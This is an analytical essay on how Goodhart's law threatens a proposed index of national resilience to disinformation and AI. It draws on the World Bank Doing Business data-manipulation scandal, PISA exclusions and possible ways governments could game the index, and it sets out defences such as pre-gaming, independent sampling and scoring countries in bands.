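An index can pass every check in its first edition and fail later, because governments and compilers learn what moves the score. This is Goodhart's law, best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control.

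### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind the law, all of which can affect a resilience index.

The regressional mechanism comes from selecting on a noisy proxy and can occur without any dishonesty. A country's score is its true resilience plus some error, so the country at the top probably owes part of its lead to luck. Suppose scores average 50, true resilience has a standard deviation of 10, and the error has a standard deviation of 5. If both follow bell curves, a country with a score of 80 has an expected resilience of 74. A donor who copies that country's policies because of its score is therefore likely to expect too much from them.

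The extremal mechanism appears when someone pushes a proxy beyond its normal range. Suppose schools in most countries teach up to 20 hours of media literacy a year, and pupils with more hours judge sources better. A ministry that wants a higher score might raise its hours to 200 by cutting history and science. Pupils would then lose background knowledge that helps them notice false claims, and more hours might no longer mean better judgement.

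The causal mechanism arises when a government acts on a proxy that does not cause the outcome. For example, honest government may make people both more trusting of each other and harder to mislead. Countries with high trust would then resist manipulation better, but an advertising campaign urging people to trust strangers would raise the survey figure for trust without making officials more honest. It might also help fraudsters.

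In the adversarial mechanism, people exploit the measure to serve their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant recount the story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward. If a donor paid fact-checking groups for every deepfake they exposed, some groups might start making deepfakes.

Some of these failures do more damage than others. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. Harm is more likely if very large gaps are fairly common. Compilers should therefore assess whether each possible trick would only waste money or would leave people easier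 to deceive.

### How governments organised themselves around Doing Business

Doing Business, the World Bank's ranking of 190 economies by their business regulations, is the best-documented case of a ranking under this kind of pressure. Each year, staff sent questionnaires to lawyers, accountants and other experts about the rules facing a standard local firm. The answers covered only the largest city, or two cities in the most populous countries. *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), an internal World Bank audit, reports that about 490,000 data points fed into 41 indicators on ten topics. Staff scored each economy on each indicator by where it fell between a fixed worst and best result, averaged the scores within each topic and then averaged the topic scores.

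Anyone who knew these rules could work out what a reform would earn. India, for example, adopted a reform to cut the time needed to register a business from 27 days to one. The scale for days ran from 100 at worst to half a day at best, and time made up a quarter of one of the ten topics. If the Bank had credited the whole cut, India's overall score would have risen by:

**(27 − 1) ÷ 99.5 × 100 × ¼ × ⅒ ≈ 0.65 points**

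That is a small change in the score, but countries in the middle of the ranking were so close together that a gain of slightly less than a point once moved China up seven places.

Governments set targets for their Doing Business rank. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) reports that King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia wanted his country in the top ten by 2010, and that President Putin ordered Russia to climb from 120th to 20th by 2018. More than 50 states had committees that used the indicators to plan reforms. The World Bank's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* reports that in Rwanda a dedicated unit drew up an action plan every year, and a parliamentary committee could fast-track the necessary laws. Morocco's committee reported to the prime minister.

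These units seem to have worked. Doshi and colleagues found that countries with a committee made 2.7 reforms a year between 2007 and 2014, compared with 1.2 elsewhere. Those countries also gained more places from each reform, about 1.03 compared with 0.55, which suggests that they chose reforms for their effect on the ranking. But Doshi and colleagues knew only which committees existed in 2015, not when governments set them up, so some committees may have followed the reforms. Governments that set up committees may also have been keener on reform from the start.

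Politicians had some reason to care about their country's rank. In an experiment, Doshi and colleagues gave 150 American investment professionals the same four economic facts about an unnamed country. Those who were also told it ranked 130th were less willing to recommend investing there than those told it ranked 30th, by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing than those given no rank. The experiment suggests that governments have more to fear from a bad rank than to gain from a good one, since a rank of 30th made no clear difference compared with no rank.

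Governments can also use rankings against political opponents at home. India's government scored its own states on a 98-point plan for business reform, and in one edition Prime Minister Modi's party governed seven of the top ten. Doshi and colleagues could not tell whether those states had cooperated more or whether the government was rewarding its allies. A national government that ranked its regions on resilience to disinformation would face the same suspicion.

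### Whether the reforms were real

Many of the reforms did change the law. The World Bank's evaluators counted 2,960 improvements to national business regulation across 184 economies since 2010. Kuwait put business registration online, for example, and Mozambique shortened the wait for an electricity connection by merging procedures. According to Doshi and colleagues, the share of countries requiring fewer than six procedures to start a business rose from 13% in 2002 to about half by 2014.

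It is harder to show how much of this the ranking caused. Doshi and colleagues tested whether reform sped up after 2006, when the Bank first published a full ranking. Costs, waiting times and the number of procedures all fell faster than before. But after adjusting for the existing downward trend, the researchers detected an effect only on costs (about 5%) and procedures (about 2%), both of borderline significance. The Bank had already been publishing the data and partial rankings for several years, which could have hidden a larger effect.

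Some reforms also existed mainly on paper. In one country, firms told the Bank's evaluators that they still had to meet an official who expected a bribe, even after the government had thoroughly streamlined construction permits. Doshi and colleagues cite evidence from surveys of firms that the official rules were largely unrelated to what firms experienced. Some firms in low-ranked countries got their permits faster than firms in high-ranked ones.

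On the other hand, several agencies that governments created to climb the ranking later went further than it required. Morocco's committee took on issues that the indicators did not cover, and Indonesia amended more than 70 laws, many of them outside the scope of Doing Business. The evaluators found such effects in many countries, though not in Afghanistan. They work for the Bank, so they are not wholly independent, but their report is critical enough elsewhere to be credible on this point. The ranking got governments to act, which a table of fifty statistics might not have done. It was much less effective at directing them to the most serious problems. In Rwanda these included low skills and costly energy, which an index of business rules did not measure.

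### How the compilers changed the data

People inside the Bank gamed the index as well. In June 2020 staff reported irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions. The Bank's reviews traced them to nine data points in four countries. Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* gives the corrected positions for three of those countries.

| Country (edition) | What staff changed | Published result | Corrected result |
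|---|---|---|---|
| China (2018) | Three figures, on starting a business, lenders' legal rights and paying taxes | 78th | 85th |
| Saudi Arabia (2020) | One more point for legal rights, and less time needed to comply with value added tax | Top improver | Not the top improver |
| United Arab Emirates (2020) | Tax compliance time, because its tax system was similar to Saudi Arabia's | Rank unaffected | Rank unaffected |
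| Azerbaijan (2020) | Three reforms not counted | Not among the top improvers | In the top ten improvers |

The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out how this had happened. For its report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), the firm reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. In 2017 the Bank was negotiating with its member countries for more capital, and Chinese officials had repeatedly complained that China's rank of 78th did not reflect its reforms. The draft of the 2018 edition ranked China 85th.

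Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked staff how China would rank if Hong Kong's data were added to its own. China would have come 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, said this was politically impossible. Staff then considered using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results, but the same rule would have raised competing countries too. A few managers then looked for individual figures they could defend changing without affecting other countries. For instance, they gave China more credit for a law on secured loans because experts disagreed about its effect. Three such changes returned China to 78th place, its rank the year before.

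Each of the new figures was plausible by itself, so a robustness test would not have exposed them. The managers had started with the result they wanted and searched for a method that produced it.

According to Machen and colleagues, the draft list of most improved countries in 2019 put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Simeon Djankov, a director at the Bank who had helped found the report, told staff to find a way to move Jordan down. A staff member went to Jordan and found that its data were correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on subjects the ranking covered. In Azerbaijan's case, Djankov suspected the government had influenced the private experts who answered the questionnaires. The team checked and confirmed most of the country's reforms, but he had three of them left out anyway.

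Several of the people involved reject these findings. Georgieva said she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations", according to *World Bank kills business climate report after ethics probe* (2021). She was by then head of the International Monetary Fund, and its board kept her in post after deciding that the evidence did not conclusively show she had played an improper role. Djankov denied having revised the 2018 report and said his decisions on Azerbaijan were correct. Machen and colleagues found no proof that Kim had ordered improper changes and did not accuse any government of misconduct.

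The Bank's safeguards called for three people to review every figure, but the internal audit found that five of the nine irregular changes had gone through all three reviews. Reviewers can catch a colleague's mistake, but they are little use when their own managers want the change. Of 15 team members the auditors interviewed, nine said they had been under pressure to manipulate data and eight said they had done so. They had kept quiet for fear of retaliation, and some were on short contracts that their managers could decline to renew.

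In December 2020 the World Bank (2020) still planned to publish another edition with corrected data. It discontinued the report on 16 September 2021, the day it released WilmerHale's findings. The economist Paul Romer, who had been responsible for the 2017 edition, writes in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that the events confirmed his earlier concern about how easily people could manipulate the rankings.

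The successor, Business Ready or B-READY, first appeared in October 2024 with 50 economies. Several of its differences from Doing Business matter for a resilience index. The Bank scores each economy separately on its regulations, its public services and how efficiently things work in practice, and does not combine the scores into an overall ranking. B-READY surveys firms as well as experts, so a government gains less from a law that nobody applies. It also gives credit for rules that protect workers or the environment, whereas Doing Business mostly rewarded lower costs for the firm. The Bank publishes the detailed data and written rules for handling them. But surveying thousands of firms is expensive, and a newspaper can still average the scores and print a league table.

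### Influencing who takes the test

A government that cannot change test or survey answers may still be able to influence who gives them. The OECD lets countries exclude some pupils from PISA, such as those with severe disabilities, but asks them to keep exclusions to about 5%. Sweden excluded about 11% in 2018, and its national audit office later concluded that schools had probably left out pupils who should have taken part. Denmark excluded 11.6% in 2022, largely because the test did not offer the reading aids that many pupils with dyslexia use in class.

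Neither figure proves an attempt to cheat, but exclusions can raise an average whatever the motive. If the excluded Danish pupils had taken the test and averaged 400 points in reading, Denmark's result would have fallen from 489 to about 479. Its score in the Media Literacy Index would have fallen by about 1.3 points, and it would have lost its share of first place.

Low response has a similar effect if weaker pupils are more likely to stay away. The OECD wants at least 80% of the sampled pupils to take the test. Ireland and the United Kingdom fell short in 2022, and follow-up checks suggested their results were somewhat too high. A country can also choose which regions take part. China entered Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Guangdong in 2015 and averaged 494 points in reading. In 2018 it replaced Guangdong with Zhejiang, a richer province, and averaged 555. The switch may not explain the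 whole rise, but it makes the two figures unreliable as a trend for China.

A test of adults is more exposed to this problem because nobody can require them to take part. Suppose 60% of a sample completes a deepfake test with an average d′ of 0.80, and the people who refused would have averaged 0.60. The true average is then 0.72, so the published score is 0.08 too high, which is more than the margin of about 0.05 from sampling 1,000 people. A government could make this worse by insisting that interviewers skip a border region or use only the official language. The compiler should publish each country's exclusion and response rates, and show how far its score would fall if the missing people had done worse than those tested.

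### How a state could game an index of resilience to AI

If the index gives points for having a media literacy strategy, the easiest way for a government to game it is to adopt one and never use it. A similar gap already exists in AI policy. Adams and colleagues found that 126 of 135 governments had made some commitment to responsible AI, but only 55% of active frameworks showed evidence of implementation. AI literacy was the strongest area, with active policies in 106 countries. That may reflect real concern for education, but a literacy programme also provokes less opposition than an independent regulator, which only 28 countries had. An unused strategy mostly wastes effort, but it can also persuade a donor that the problem is solved.

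A government could also teach people the answers to a known deepfake quiz. When Hashmi and colleagues showed people the same clips again after telling them the answers, accuracy on one set rose by about five percentage points. For people with no bias towards either answer, that would raise d′ from about 0.68 to 0.94, which could easily be mistaken for the effect of a successful national training programme. This would be hard to do with a random sample of adults. If only a fifth of them had practised, average d′ would rise by about 0.05, no more than the margin of error. Leaked items are a much greater danger in schools, where teachers can drill nearly everyone who will take the test.

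Encouraging distrust of all media is worse, because it does harm. Suppose that people have a d′ of 0.8 and no bias, and that a government campaign tells them to assume every clip is fake. If their bias shifts to −0.5, they will catch 82% of fakes instead of 66%, but they will also reject 54% of genuine clips instead of 34%. The country's score would rise on an index that counts only detected fakes, although the bias measure, c, would show the shift. Some governments would welcome the extra distrust, because a minister caught on a genuine recording can deny it more easily if most voters think that recordings prove nothing.

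If incident counts lower a country's score, the index gives its government a reason to suppress reports of incidents. Official fraud totals already make countries look safer when their police record few cases. A government could produce the same effect deliberately by narrowing the legal definition of a deepfake, classifying reports of election interference or cutting funding for the groups that document it. A compiler should use surveys of whether people have lost money to fraud, and treat official counts as a measure of how well the authorities keep records.

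### Defences and what they cost

Before publishing an index, a compiler can ask a few well-informed people to find the easiest ways to raise a country's score without making anyone harder to manipulate. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, calls this pre-gaming. It takes a few days and would probably have caught all four tricks above. He warns against answering each trick with a detailed rule. For instance, a rule that teachers must spend 30 hours on deepfakes would stop good teachers from using the time better.

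**Independent data collection** gives governments less control over the figures. The compiler hires her own interviewers and draws her own sample, about 2,260 people per country for a persuasion test. This is expensive, and she may need official permission to run a survey, which the governments most likely to cheat are also the most likely to refuse. If they do, she should leave the country unranked, since accepting official figures instead would reward the refusal. Paying her own experts is not a complete solution either, given the suspicions about Azerbaijan's respondents.

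**Unpublished and rotating items** make it harder to teach to the test. Manheim points out that secrecy becomes less effective as people work out what the compiler is measuring, and that it makes participants doubt whether the measure is fair. A compiler can reduce these problems by publishing each clip when she retires it. She could also give the full set to an outside auditor before testing starts, so the auditor can confirm that she didn't drop awkward items afterwards. She still can't let critics examine the current clips, and she has to pay for new ones in every edition.

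The weights can also be kept secret. Manheim suggests setting some of them after participants have acted, or drawing them at random, so that nobody knows in advance which indicator to push. But the weights would then fit the compiler's idea of resilience less well, and changes between editions would be hard to interpret. A compiler who chose the weights herself after seeing the data would also have the freedom that the Bank's managers abused. For a country index, it is safer to publish fixed weights and keep only the test items secret.

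**Evidence that anyone can check** is the best defence against strategies that governments adopt but don't carry out. Adams and colleagues look for a policy and also for a body responsible for carrying it out, a plan, a budget and monitoring. A compiler could go further and ask a random sample of schools for their timetables. This takes researchers who know the local language in every country, and it favours states with good public archives. Checking also makes it harder for the compiler to manipulate the index. Machen and colleagues recommended that the Bank consider giving outside researchers the underlying data after each edition. That is difficult if respondents need anonymity, as critics of an authoritarian government do.

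After the scandal, the Bank received two partly conflicting pieces of advice. The internal audit's action plan called for circulating late changes within the Bank at least two weeks before publication, so that colleagues could spot improper ones. Machen and colleagues suggested keeping the rankings inside the team until they were final, so that nobody had time to apply pressure. A compiler can partly follow both by showing each country's reviewers only that country's data, so that they can check the figures but can't work out the rank. She should also ban changes of method within an edition, log who altered each figure and why, and give staff someone outside the organisation to report pressure to.

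**Comparing official answers with civil society's** exposes some policies that exist only on paper, which is why the Council of Europe's RESIST method scores the two separately. The comparison works only where civil society is independent. A government can close the gap without improving anything by funding friendly organisations to give good answers or frightening critical ones into silence. Elsewhere, groups that depend on grants for media literacy work may have a reason to exaggerate the problem. The compiler should choose the organisations herself, keep their answers confidential and check a few of the claims on site.

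**Penalties for contradictory evidence** make it riskier for governments to claim protections that they violate in practice. A resilience index could copy the penalty that Adams and colleagues apply for unacceptably risky AI, and use it against governments that run covert AI propaganda against their own citizens. But evidence of such propaganda usually comes from journalists, courts or leaks, so the penalty will fall mainly on countries where these sources can operate, and a secretive government would keep its full score. To reduce this bias, the compiler should record how hard it was to investigate each country, and mark the result as unknown where nobody could have investigated.

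**Separating the compiler from advisory work** would have removed one of the main conflicts of interest in Doing Business. Most of the employees Machen and colleagues interviewed raised the problem that the Bank sold advice to countries it ranked. The Bank's evaluators found that its clients seldom saw this as a conflict, but several had sought the Bank's help because they thought it knew how to raise their scores. However, a strict separation prevents the people who understand the indicators best from helping governments improve. The Council of Europe has a milder version of this double role with RESIST, because it uses the assessment to design its support for the country. RESIST doesn't rank countries, so there is less to gain from a flattering result.

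Funders can also influence an index. Adams and colleagues disclose that their work received money from British and Canadian public bodies. Disclosure lets readers look for favouritism but does not prevent it. It would help to have several funders who commit their money for years at a time and see the scores only when everyone else does. Fewer funders will accept those terms, and an agency that wants an index to guide its own programmes, as USAID did with AidData's, is especially unlikely to.

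A compiler can also reduce the reward for cheating. Manheim suggests setting a standard to meet instead of a score to maximise. If a resilience index sorted countries into three or four bands, most governments would gain nothing from an extra half-point. But those just below a boundary would have more reason to cheat, and those well above one could stop trying to improve. Bands are still the better choice because the data can rarely support finer distinctions.
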